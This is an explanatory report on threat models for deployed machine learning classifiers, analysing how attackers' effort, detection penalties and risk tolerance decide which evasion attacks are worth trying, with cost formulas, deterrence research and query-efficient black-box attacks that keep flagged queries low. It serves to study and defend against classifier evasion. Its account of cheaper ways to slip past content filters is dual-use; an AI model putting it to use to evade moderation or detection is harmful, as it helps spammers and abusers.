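# How attackers' tolerance for cost and risk shapes the threat to deployed machine learning classifiers

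## What does a threat model assume about an attacker?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories. To build one with machine learning, engineers run a training algorithm on labelled examples, such as emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. This produces a model that can label new inputs. A deployed classifier is a trained model in live use inside a larger system, where it usually labels each input as allowed or flagged. Social networks use such models to screen uploads, mail services to detect phishing, building owners to check faces at the door, and companies to monitor their network traffic.

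In each of these settings, some people gain from a wrong label. Security researchers describe such people with a threat model, a stated set of assumptions about an attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. The owner of a classifier can use a threat model in this form to see what an attacker could do, but it is much less useful for judging whether anyone would try. That depends on what success is worth, how much work the attack takes, how likely detection is, what the attacker would lose if detected, and how large a loss the attacker will risk.

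### Thresholds, false alarms and misses

Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. A linear classifier, a simple kind long popular for spam filtering, assigns a weight to each feature of the input, such as the presence of a certain word. It adds up the weights of the features it finds and flags the message if the total exceeds the threshold.

A classifier can raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless input, or miss a harmful one. Lowering the threshold for flagging gives fewer misses but more false alarms, so the right threshold depends on how much each mistake harms the owner. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) expresses this as a rule: flag an input only if the odds that it is malicious exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If losing a legitimate email is five times as bad as delivering a piece of spam,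 the filter should flag only messages with a probability of being spam above five in six. A spammer can therefore get past that filter with a message that still looks more likely to be spam than not.

Evasion means getting an input past a deployed classifier that should flag it, which in statistical terms is a miss, or type II error. Machine learning papers often use the word more loosely, for any misclassification that an attacker causes after training. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) want to reserve it for the attacker's goal, whatever the means, and this report does the same.

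An attacker's methods need not involve the model much, because the model is one component among several. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook fights spam with four layers of checks. The first looks for automation, such as scripts and bots. The second checks whether the account or access token is genuine, and the third compares the account's behaviour with that of ordinary users. Only the fourth examines the content, using the nudity and hate-speech models that researchers like to attack. Facebook then decides, in a separate step, whether to ban the user, remove the post, show a puzzle meant to stop bots, or wait and see. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible, and may get different responses to the same post on different days.

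An attacker who has found a picture that fools a nudity classifier still needs an account that looks real and has to post at a human pace. Both take time or money, and a threat model that covers only the classifier leaves them out.

### Adversarial examples and the norm-bounded attacker

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses "adversarial example" broadly, to mean any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Most research uses a narrower definition. It starts with an input x, written as a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel), with true label y. The model f classifies x correctly, so f(x) = y. The attacker adds a change δ and succeeds if the true label stays the same but the model's label does not, so f(x + δ) ≠ y.

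Without some limit the attacker could swap in a different picture altogether. The usual rules therefore cap the size of the change:

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here ε is a small fixed number and ‖·‖ₚ is a norm, a way of measuring size. With p = ∞ the norm is the largest change to any single pixel. With p = 2 it is straight-line distance, and with p = 0 (loosely called a norm) it counts how many features have changed. The attacker looks for the δ within this limit that maximises L(x + δ, y), where L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the right answer. An attacker with a full copy of the model can compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises L fastest, take many small steps along it, and trim the change back whenever it exceeds ε. Researchers then report how often the attack succeeds on a set of test inputs.

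Gilmer and colleagues call these the standard rules and attribute them to well over fifty papers on defences. The rules are appealing because anyone can run the same test on the same images and compare results, and because a tiny change to an image almost never alters what it shows.

The measure works poorly for data other than images. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) describe a loan application in which the attacker changes "employed" to "unemployed". This alters only one field, the smallest possible change by count, but it makes a different application. Even for images the measure is imperfect. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting a picture by one pixel is barely visible to a person but is an enormous change in any of these norms.

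### Goal, knowledge, capabilities, strategy

The norm-bounded attacker is one set of assumptions about the four standard elements of a threat model. Describing a spammer on a social network would require quite different assumptions.

The goal is what the attacker wants from the system. The norm-bounded attacker wants the classifier to give any wrong label, or sometimes a particular one. The spammer wants clicks, and a wrong label is at most a means of getting them. Other attackers want to copy the model, or to make it so unreliable that its owner switches it off.

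Knowledge covers the training data, the features the model uses and the learning algorithm. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend three levels of knowledge, which are perfect, limited and zero. The older terms are white-box, grey-box and black-box, but their review found papers that use these in conflicting ways. For instance, an attacker who lacks the training data is white-box in one paper and grey-box in another. They also recommend stating the level for each component of the system, since an attacker may know every parameter of a published model and nothing about the steps that process an image before it reaches the model. An attacker with zero knowledge of the system can still be skilled. Apruzzese and colleagues would assume, for example, that a phisher who knows nothing about the detector still knows web pages well.

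Capabilities are what the attacker can send, alter and observe. Whether the attacker can see a score, only a label, or nothing matters a great deal. The strategy is how the attacker uses knowledge and capabilities. An attacker with perfect knowledge can use the model's gradients. One with less can send many queries and learn from the answers, develop the attack on a surrogate (a model of the same kind that the attacker builds) and hope it also works on the target, or guess. Phishers seem to do something closer to guessing.

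In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who build AI systems in industry about access to those systems. Each of the six attack types they examined was possible somewhere in the sample. But research on these attacks often assumed attackers could do more than they can in practice, above all in the number of queries it allowed for evasion without inside knowledge. Organisations tended either to let outsiders query a model and see its outputs, or to give them no access at all.

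### What the norm leaves out

None of the four elements accounts for the resources an attacker uses or the risks they take. This omission matters most in the norm-bounded version, which imposes no penalty for changes smaller than ε or for failed attempts.

The first thing missing from these threat models is the attacker's effort. In 2022 Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in a public exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce that computing an adversarial example is the easy part of attacking a malware detector, and that the hard part is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no common fingerprint. Learning about the target also takes effort. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines a published attack in which a doctor or nurse hides improper access to patient records from a hospital's anomaly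 detector. The attacker knows the detector perfectly and, even in the harder variant, knows 30% of a week's access log, or about 24,700 entries. A physician who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would witness about 140. Getting the rest, and the model, would probably take help from the IT department, and an insider there could bypass the detector entirely.

A threat model also makes assumptions about how likely an attacker is to be detected and what the penalty would be. Eykholt and colleagues object that most published attacks consider only the exploitation step and skip the probing that has to come first, which is highly visible. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social network might ban someone the first time they try to upload a pornographic image. A threat model that allows thousands of attempts without penalty does not describe an attacker who loses their account the first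 time the classifier labels an input as bad.

Finally, these threat models omit the attacker's easier options. Researchers often use the example of a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues respond with a photograph of a stop sign that has been knocked over. Knocking a sign down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. They make the same argument about licence plates. Tricking the plate reader may only trigger a human review, so a spray or some fake mud that also defeats the human is a better choice for the driver.

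There are still serious reasons to make generous assumptions about an attacker's abilities. Many proposed defences looked strong until someone attacked them more carefully; Gilmer and colleagues count 18 that failed this way in three papers. If a defence holds against an attacker with perfect knowledge and unlimited tries, it should hold against a weaker one, whereas artificially limiting the attacker makes it easy for researchers to overestimate a defence. Apruzzese and colleagues accept these generous assumptions as a research practice.

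The norm-bounded attacker is a worst case only within the ε limit. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the standard rules. They altered only background pixels, by as much as they liked, so that each digit stayed readable. The defence failed every time. They then drew a line at random across the image, using no knowledge of the model, and found an error after a median of six queries. By every measure except the size of the change, this second attacker is far weaker than the one the defence was built to stop. An owner should expect low-effort, obvious attacks of this kind first, and robustness within ε gives little information about them.

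### How cost entered the field and mostly left it

In early work on evasion, Dalvi and colleagues (2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and a spammer who both account for costs. The spammer changes a message only if the cheapest change that gets it past the filter costs less than the gain from delivering it. The model assumed that each side had full information about the other, which Dalvi and colleagues acknowledged was unlikely in practice.

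A year later Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. Their attacker has to learn about it by sending queries, and has an adversarial cost function a(x) that assigns a cost to every possible message x. Write b for the message with the best sales pitch. Their main example of a cost function is

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − bᵢ|

where i runs over the features and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. Suppose that deleting the product's name costs 10 and misspelling a filler word costs 1. A version with four misspellings then costs 4 and beats a version without the name, provided both get through. The attacker's target is the minimal adversarial cost, the lowest a(x) among all messages the filter allows. Lowd and Meek proved that against a linear classifier with continuous features an attacker can get as close to this minimum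 as desired with a manageable number of queries (one that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem). With yes-or-no features and equal costs, the attacker can get within a factor of two.

In 2010, *Classifier Evasion*, by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, added queries as a second kind of cost. More queries take more resources and arouse more suspicion, and an attacker who spreads them over several webmail accounts to avoid notice has to do extra work. The paper called the attacker's task near-optimal evasion, which means finding an input whose cost is close to the minimum with as few queries as possible. Its theory counts queries but does not cover what happens to an attacker when one of them raises an alarm.

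Nelson and colleagues also remarked that the cost function is typically a distance from the attacker's preferred input, for example an lₚ distance. The standard rules use the same quantity differently. Lowd and Meek treated distance as a cost that rose with the size of the change, but when research on image models took off in the mid-2010s, distance became a fixed limit. Expressed as a cost function, this limit gives the norm-bounded attacker a cost of zero for any change up to ε and an infinite cost beyond it. Security was hardly the test's original purpose. According to Gilmer and colleagues, whose co-author Ian Goodfellow had helped to define the test, it started as a toy problem that would be easy to score, in the hope that solutions would carry over to other settings, which on the whole they did not.

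"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of rules about what attackers may do, and does so for security reasons, should be able to name at least one plausible, motivated attacker who would follow them. The paper easily finds such attackers for several sets of rules. For example, a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop and distort the picture as long as viewers can still enjoy the fight, and a spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement. But the paper found no compelling example of a real product or service where an attacker would need to make changes that no human can see.

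Later surveys suggest a partial response. Apruzzese and colleagues examined all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. They found that 27% made no mention of economics, while 57% tried to measure a cost. The 57% somewhat overstates the field's attention to cost, since a count of queries or a loss of performance was enough to qualify, and Apruzzese and colleagues complain that papers often left out human time and expertise. They do highlight three attack papers that used real currency, including one on fooling object detectors with light from projectors, some of which sell for a few hundred dollars.

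In a newer survey, Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on attacks against models that work on tables of data, such as credit records. Of these, 18 dealt with efficiency (running time, memory or queries), another 11 acknowledged that it matters, and 24 didn't mention it. They single out as an exception a paper that measured success by the money a bank lost. The two surveys differ too much in scope to show a trend, and neither counted how many papers include a penalty for getting caught.

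### The costs an attacker can face

Attack value is what success is worth to the attacker. The attacker weighs it against the effort cost, which they incur whether or not the attack works, and the failure cost, which they incur if an attempt fails. The detection penalty is the part of the failure cost that comes from being noticed. It can be a replaceable loss, meaning something the attacker can buy again before another attempt, or an irreplaceable loss, which permanently ends the attempt. Risk tolerance is how large a possible loss an attacker accepts for a given expected gain.

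In everyday terms, an attacker may have to reckon with:

- Time: a spammer spends an evening rewording one advertisement.
- Skill: a would-be phisher has to learn how web pages work.
- Money: someone on a shop's watch list buys a wig and glasses.
- Computing: a malware author rents a server to test new versions.
- A weaker product: an advertiser misspells the name of a pill, and fewer readers order it.
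- A missed chance: a ticket scammer's post stays blocked until the concert is over.
- A replaceable loss: a troll loses a free account and opens another the next morning.
- A burned tool: antivirus companies get hold of one copy of a malicious program and start blocking all the others.
- An irreplaceable loss: border police arrest a traveller whose disguise did not work.
- A diplomatic response: a government traces a break-in to a foreign state and expels some of its diplomats.

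## How does fear of being caught change which attacks are worth trying?

A simple calculation of an attacker's gains, costs and possible losses can show whether an attack is worth trying. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how security changes the result, either by increasing the resources an attack takes or by increasing what the attacker loses if it fails.

### The expected payoff of one attempt

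Take a single attempt. Let p be the probability of success, V the attack value, c the effort cost, q the probability of detection and L the detection penalty, with everything except the probabilities in money. The expected payoff is

E = pV − c − qL

An attack's expected payoff is the average result the attacker would get from many attempts of the same kind. Suppose a scam advertisement would earn $200 if it got past a social network's filter, which happens 30% of the time. Writing it takes $10 worth of work, and the scammer loses a $20 account in half of all attempts. The expected payoff is 60 − 10 − 10 = $40. If the network kept the same filter but took advertisements only from verified business accounts, which cost the scammer $150 each, the expected payoff would be 60 − 10 − 75 = −$25, and the scam would lose money on average.

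The probabilities of succeeding and of being caught need not add up to one. An attempt can fail without anyone noticing, and an attacker can earn money from an advertisement before the network bans the account. If the attacker also loses something by failing unnoticed, such as ticket sales before a concert, the formula needs another term.

The formula adapts a model from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. Utility is the economist's measure of how much a person values an outcome. With q for the probability of conviction, Y for the income from the offence and f for the punishment expressed in money, Becker's expected utility is

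EU = q·U(Y − f) + (1 − q)·U(Y)

If utility rises in proportion to money, expected utility reduces to Y − qf. Replacing Y with the attacker's average gain minus effort, pV − c, gives pV − c − qf.

In Becker's model, a person commits an offence only if they expect to gain more from it than from the alternatives. A spammer who can make $40 from an hour's work on one network will not spend that hour on a better-defended one for $15. The alternatives include legal work. In *Criminal Deterrence*, a review of research by economists, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) found considerable evidence that crime responds to attractive opportunities in the legitimate labour market.

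### Risk tolerance

A 10% chance of losing $300,000 lowers the expected payoff by exactly as much as a certain loss of $30,000. Many people would not treat the two as equal, since losing $300,000 might cost them their home. A common way to represent this is exponential utility:

u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/R)

Here x is the gain or loss and R is the attacker's risk tolerance, both in dollars. The curve flattens as gains grow and steepens as losses grow, so a large loss counts for more than its dollar amount. The smaller R is, the stronger this effect. An attacker with risk tolerance R is roughly indifferent between taking and refusing a coin flip that wins R or loses half of R.

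An attack with a 90% chance of gaining $50,000 and a 10% chance of losing $300,000 has an expected value of $45,000 − $30,000 = $15,000, so an attacker who cared only about the average outcome would go ahead. The table shows the result for three levels of risk tolerance.

| R | Utility of the gain | Utility of the loss | Expected utility | Equivalent sure amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.393 | −19.086 | −1.554 | −$93,800 |
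| $450,000 | 0.105 | −0.948 | about 0 | about $0 |
| $1,000,000 | 0.049 | −0.350 | +0.009 | +$8,900 |

An attacker with R = $100,000 refuses, and would pay up to $93,800 to get out of the gamble. An attacker with R = $1,000,000 accepts, but values the attack at $8,900, below its average of $15,000. Attackers switch from refusing to accepting near R = $450,000. The classifier, its detection rate and the penalty are the same in every case, so an owner who knows only these cannot tell whether the attack will happen.

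The severity of a penalty also varies between people. Becker put a money value on a prison sentence by adding up the prisoner's lost earnings and the value of their lost freedom. By that measure, the same sentence costs a well-paid programmer more than an unemployed one.

A cautious attacker can also keep attacking but risk less. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (Hirota, 2025) includes in its classification of attackers an evader who attacks less intensely because detection would be so harmful to them. For a spammer, that could mean sending fewer messages a day.

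### Repeated attempts and replaceable losses

The calculation changes when the attacker can try more than once. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, gets the attacker caught with probability d, and otherwise has no result, in which case the attacker tries again.

If detection is an irreplaceable loss, it ends the attempts for good. Let P be the chance of ever succeeding. The attacker either succeeds now, or gets no result and is back at the start with the same chance P, so

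P = s + (1 − s − d)P, which gives P = s/(s + d)

Attempts without a result drop out of the answer. Only the ratio of success to detection matters, and patience alone does not improve it.

If detection is a replaceable loss, the attacker pays a price a for a new account and carries on. Each attempt also takes effort worth e. An attempt therefore costs e + d·a on average, and a success takes 1/s attempts on average, so the expected cost of one success is

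(e + d·a)/s

Suppose a traveller in disguise and a spammer each have a 1% chance of success (s = 0.01) and a 20% chance of detection (d = 0.2) per attempt. The traveller, for whom detection means arrest, gets through 4.8% of the time. The spammer, who pays $5 for an account and $0.10 in effort per attempt, always succeeds eventually. Each success costs the spammer $110 on average, $10 for 100 attempts and $100 for 20 replacement accounts. If a success earns more than that, the spammer makes a profit even though the classifier catches 20 attempts for every one it lets through.

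The spammer has the same 4.8% chance with each account as the traveller has, but keeps buying new accounts and uses about 21 in all, including the first.

The break-even point also has the same form for both, with the traveller's penalty L replacing the account price a. A traveller who looks only at averages should try if V exceeds (e + d·L)/s, which here means that getting through must be worth more than 20 times the penalty. Few journeys are worth that much when the penalty is arrest, though plenty of spam campaigns are worth 20 times the price of an account.

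An owner can make the spammer's attack more expensive without improving the model. Doubling the price of an account raises the cost of a success from $110 to $210, almost as much as halving the success rate, which raises it to $220. The formulas assume that s and d stay constant, but an attacker may learn from earlier attempts, and an owner may learn to link new accounts to banned ones.

### Certainty and severity of punishment

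A classifier's owner or a government can discourage attacks by raising the probability of detection or the penalty. Doubling either has the same effect on the attacker's expected payoff. For the same average loss, however, a risk-averse attacker should fear a rare, huge penalty more than a frequent, small one, so raising the penalty should deter them more. Research on ordinary crime mostly suggests the opposite, that raising the probability of detection deters more than raising the penalty.

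Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a review of this research, singles out five convincing studies of the threat of prison. One was a randomised trial in which courts tried different ways of getting people to pay overdue fines. The imminent threat of even a short stay in jail worked well. The other studies concerned longer or harsher sentences:

- Under California's "three strikes" law, a third serious conviction brought 25 years or more. People with two strikes had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of something lesser.
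- Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect.
- Two studies looked for a drop in offending when young people reach the age at which adult courts, with their heavier sentences, take over. Neither found one.

Nagin concludes that making an already long sentence longer adds little deterrence, possibly none.

The evidence on policing is stronger. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, street robberies rose sharply. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, police roughly doubled their patrols in high-crime places, and calls about crime there fell by 6% to 13%. Nagin argues that people are deterred by the likelihood of arrest in particular, rather than of conviction or prison. This may be partly because an arrest brings shame, and sometimes the loss of a job, whatever the court later decides.

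Other reviews broadly agree. Chalfin and McCrary found far more evidence that crime responds to police than to the severity of sanctions. Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

But making punishment certain does not always reduce offending much. Project HOPE, a probation programme that began in Hawaii, responded to every violation with a short, immediate jail term, and other places copied it. Pattavina, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs*, combined 24 evaluations of such programmes and found only a very small reduction in reoffending.

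Judges have a rule of thumb that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Becker concluded from this that offenders prefer risk, at least over the range of punishments they actually face. If the probability of punishment rises by some percentage and the punishment falls to match, the average punishment stays the same but the gamble becomes less extreme. Only people who like gambling should be more deterred by this change. If Becker is right, exponential utility with a positive R is the wrong model for offenders.

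However, this conclusion depends on whether offenders keep the proceeds after a conviction, as they do in Becker's model. The *Encyclopedia of Law and Economics*, on FindLaw, credits Brown and Reynolds with showing this in 1973. If offenders lose the proceeds when police catch them, a higher probability of detection increases both their risk of punishment and their risk of losing the gain.

In the $50,000 attack, an attacker who is caught earns nothing and also pays the penalty. Raising the probability of detection by a tenth, from 10% to 11%, lowers the expected value by $3,500, while raising the penalty by a tenth, from $300,000 to $330,000, lowers it by only $3,000. The higher probability would therefore deter a risk-neutral attacker more, and the same is true of a mildly risk-averse one with R = $2,000,000. This version fits attacks on classifiers better than Becker's because an upload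 that the classifier blocks earns nothing. Attackers who respond more to the probability of detection than to the size of the penalty do not necessarily enjoy risk.

Street crime is an imperfect guide to online attacks. In occupied Denmark, fraud rose much less than robbery, presumably because fraudsters had never worried much about officers on patrol. Closer evidence comes from "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a site or home connection with traffic until it stops working. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared five years of attack records with the dates of police actions. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect. After the FBI seized 15 booter domains and arrested three operators in December 2018, attacks stayed about a third below the expected level for at least ten weeks. Other factors may have contributed to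 the drop, but the findings fit the pattern from street crime, where sentences matter less than direct intervention.

It is less clear that fear was responsible. Collier and colleagues point out that the most successful actions made working booters harder to find, which means more effort for customers whether or not they are afraid.

A later crackdown shows how sellers recover when they can replace what they lose. In December 2022 police seized 49 booter domains. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that over half of the sites returned, typically within a day. When police seized another 13 domains in May 2023, every booter involved came back, typically within two days. A new domain costs very little, but the returning sites had 80% to 90% less traffic than before. An estimate of a seller's loss should therefore include customers and reputation as well as the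 fee for a new domain. Even so, the fall in attacks worldwide lasted about six weeks at most.

### Attackers who avoid new work

Effort alone can stop people from trying an attack. In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) studied mass attackers, who target large numbers of computers without caring much which ones. Earlier research had found that these attackers exploited only about 100 of the 50,000 software flaws in public databases.

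The model attacker is indifferent to risk and faces no punishment. Building a new exploit has a large fixed cost C, while keeping an old one running costs almost nothing. The old exploit earns less over time as owners patch their machines, and at some point the new one becomes worth building. Allodi and colleagues derive the best moment to switch:

T* = (1/δ) · log[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) · Δθ · N]

Here r is the revenue per machine, N the number of machines, Δθ the additional share of them that the new exploit can reach, λ the rate at which owners patch, and δ the rate at which the attacker discounts later income. The attacker waits longer if the exploit costs more to build, and less time if it reaches many additional machines. A second exploit for the same version of the same program reaches no additional machines, so the attacker has little reason to build it.

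To test this, Allodi and colleagues used attack records from more than a million computers running Symantec security software. They looked at pairs of successive attacks and checked whether the later one used the same flaw. An attack on a new flaw became more likely than another on the old one only after about 800 days. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% relied on the same exploit. Attackers also favoured flaws that were easy to exploit, and generally used one flaw per version of a program. The one exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7. The exploits for the two were essentially the same code with different variable names, so the second took almost no work to make.

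The pattern is clear, but work aversion may not be the cause. Allodi and colleagues consider two other explanations, that only a handful of people have the skill to write exploits and that attackers struggle to find suppliers for the parts they need. They think the first is hard to reconcile with busy underground markets where many sellers compete, but they cannot exclude either. The statistical model accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines each pair of attacks hit. It covers only mass attackers, not groups that tailor their methods to a few valuable targets.

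If the same reasoning applies to classifiers, an attacker whose existing methods still work has no reason to learn about gradients. In the exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Berlin of Sophos also asked why anyone should prioritize adversarial examples when so many other, more common attacks already evaded detection.

The delay exists only because new attacks are expensive. If the cost C falls to zero, the model's attacker may use any flaw at any time, like the all-powerful attacker that security standards often assume. Symantec's records date from 2013 or earlier, when people had to write exploits by hand. If AI systems could write exploits cheaply, the long delays in those records would be a poor guide to the future.

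### Attackers who misjudge the odds

These models seem to work only if attackers know the probabilities and calculate well, and there is good reason to doubt that they do. *Arrested Development*, a criminology paper, reports that several earlier studies looked for a link between the actual risk of punishment and people's beliefs about it, and found none. Changing the risk will not deter offenders who don't notice the change.

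More accurate beliefs about punishment may not deter people either. In one study of young offenders that Nagin reviews, young men thought jail for car theft became 5.2 percentage points more likely, on average, once the law treated them as adults, but they reported no clear change in their behaviour.

Many booter customers also wrongly believe that the service is legal. Between December 2017 and June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that such attacks are a crime. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while those on other major countries kept rising. Collier and colleagues think the campaign undermined booter users' shared belief that the attacks were harmless and more or less legal. They doubt that it worked by changing how people weighed the risks, and think it mainly deterred newcomers.

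Misjudging risk can also make people too cautious. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017), people tend to overestimate how likely rare events are, so a small change in a very low perceived risk may greatly affect their behaviour.

One reply is that the formula should use the attacker's own estimates of the probabilities, even if they are wrong. Becker explicitly did not assume perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation". The model can then still describe individuals, but it is harder to use, because a classifier's owner can measure its detection rate much more easily than an attacker's beliefs about that rate.

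A better reply is that a population of attackers can respond to costs even if its members calculate badly, partly because their money runs out. Suppose a spammer never works out the odds and keeps going until a $100 budget is gone. If accounts cost $5 each and the odds are the same as before, the spammer can buy 20 accounts and has a 62% chance of at least one success. At $50 per account, the spammer can buy only two, and the chance drops to 9%. Successful spam becomes rarer when accounts cost more, as the formula predicts, even though the spammer never used the formula. Becker had made a similar argument about impulsive consumers in a 1962 paper, *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*.

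Allodi and colleagues note that mass attackers rarely develop their own methods and mostly take them from a shared pool, for instance by buying them on underground markets. If customers keep the tools that make money and drop the others, imitation also leads most attackers to cost-effective methods, even if they haven't compared them.

Selection and imitation steer attackers toward the choices with the best expected payoff only when results are frequent and visible. A spammer who loses 20 accounts in a week soon finds out which messages cause bans. Arrests are rare, and the people arrested leave the market, often without passing on what they learned. Newcomers then copy attackers who have not yet been arrested, and may greatly underestimate the danger. Expected payoff is therefore likely to describe behaviour better for replaceable losses, such as accounts, than for irreplaceable ones, such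 as years in prison.

### Attackers who want to be noticed

For some attackers, detection brings a benefit. If being noticed is worth B, the expected payoff becomes

E = pV − c + q(B − L)

When B is larger than L, a higher detection rate makes the attack more attractive. The benefit B need not be money. Becker counted both "psychic" and financial income from an offence, and Allodi and colleagues note that an attacker's revenue can be kudos on hacker forums. A vandal who wants a reaction may value a public ban more than the lost account. A silent block works better against this attacker because it lowers p without raising B.

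Other attackers gain from the damage that detection does. Hirota describes a "suppressive" adversary, who gains more the wider the gap is between how well a group of people could do and how well they actually do. Such an attacker could set off alarms on purpose, hoping that the owner will either stop trusting the classifier or tighten it until it blocks legitimate users.

An attacker may want an attack to be noticed without wanting the police to know who did it. Many booters display a running total of their attacks on their websites, presumably to impress customers, but hide where they host the sites. In the formula, B comes from an audience seeing the attack and L comes mostly from the authorities identifying the attacker, so the two should have separate probabilities.

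Fear of being identified can even make an attack more widely available. In September 2016 someone used Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, to take part in what was reportedly the largest denial-of-service attack until then. Mirai's author then published its source code. According to Collier and colleagues, the author apparently feared arrest, and a public release would provide an excuse for having a copy. Three weeks after the release, a Mirai network attacked the internet infrastructure company Dyn and disrupted Twitter, PayPal and Netflix.

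## What does it cost to probe a classifier that punishes flagged inputs?

An attacker without a copy of a classifier usually learns about it by sending queries. Many services reveal only a label, or only whether a post appears. The attacker sends an input and uses each answer to decide how to alter it before sending it again.

The Boundary Attack, which introduced this approach for image classifiers, needed more than 100,000 queries to reliably find a small change that altered the label. Later attacks cut that number by a factor of ten to a thousand. Researchers judged these attacks by their total number of queries, which makes sense if the attacker pays a fixed fee per image. On a social network, however, the consequences of a query depend on how the filter classifies the image. An uploader can lose their account if the filter catches a pornographic picture, but risks almost nothing by uploading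 a selfie.

### A price for each kind of query

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, proposed a cost function that separates the two cases. A flagged query is an input that the classifier labels as bad, whatever it really shows. A photograph of a puppy that the filter mistakes for pornography is a flagged query, and a pornographic picture that gets through is not. The attacker's cost is

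cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Here Q_total is the total number of queries, and c₀ is the small base cost of sending each one. Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries, and c_flagged is the much larger additional cost of each flagged query.

When the penalty is a replaceable loss, c_flagged is the price of an account divided by the number of violations that gets it banned. If a network bans users after ten violations and a new account costs $5, each flagged query costs 50 cents. This formula gives the cost of the queries within a single attack, while the earlier formula for replaceable losses gave the cost of a success over many attempts.

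Debenedetti and colleagues counted the flagged queries that existing attacks made against a standard image classifier. They used pictures from ImageNet, a general collection of photographs, so they treated each picture's original class as forbidden. An attack on a picture of a dog, for example, had to stop the classifier from answering "dog", and every "dog" answer counted as flagged. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to reach a set size of change.

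| Attack | How it measures the change | Total queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Straight-line distance | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| Boundary | Straight-line distance | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | Straight-line distance | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | Straight-line distance | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | Largest change to a pixel | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
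| RayS | Largest change to a pixel | 328 | 244 | 74% |

The classifier flagged at least about half of the queries in every case. Even RayS, by far the most efficient attack, would get 24 accounts banned on a network that bans users after ten violations.

### The egg-dropping puzzle

The flagged share is so high because these attacks search for the boundary where the classifier's answer changes, and they test points on both sides of it. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this search to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With plenty of eggs, the quickest method is to start halfway up and keep halving the range, which breaks an egg in about half of the drops. Someone with a single egg has to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time until it breaks. Someone with two eggs can climb in large steps until the first one breaks, then return to the last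 safe floor and go up one floor at a time with the second.

Each drop represents one of the attacker's queries, and each broken egg represents a query that gets flagged. The table shows the approximate average cost of each of the three methods in a building of 10,000 floors, where an ordinary drop costs 1.

| Method | Drops | Broken eggs | Cost if a broken egg adds 10 | Cost if it adds 1,000 | Cost if it adds 100,000 |
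|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 14 | 7 | 84 | 7,014 | 700,014 |
| Two eggs, steps of 100 floors | 100 | 2 | 120 | 2,100 | 200,100 |
| One egg | 5,000 | 1 | 5,010 | 6,000 | 105,000 |

Each method is cheapest at one of the three prices, so an owner who makes flagged queries more expensive also changes which method a sensible attacker uses.

Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned existing attacks around the one-egg method and cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The number of extra unflagged queries this required varied greatly between attacks. The new version of RayS needed about 103 flagged queries instead of 244, and its total rose only from 328 to about 390. This change benefits the attacker if a flagged query costs at least about one and a half times as much as an unflagged one. The attacks that measure straight-line distance needed 350 to 1,400 times more unflagged queries.

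HopSkipJump had the worst trade-off, with flagged queries falling from 953 to about 610 while unflagged ones rose from about 800 to more than a million. On these figures, the new version is cheaper only if a flagged query costs over 3,300 times as much as an unflagged one.

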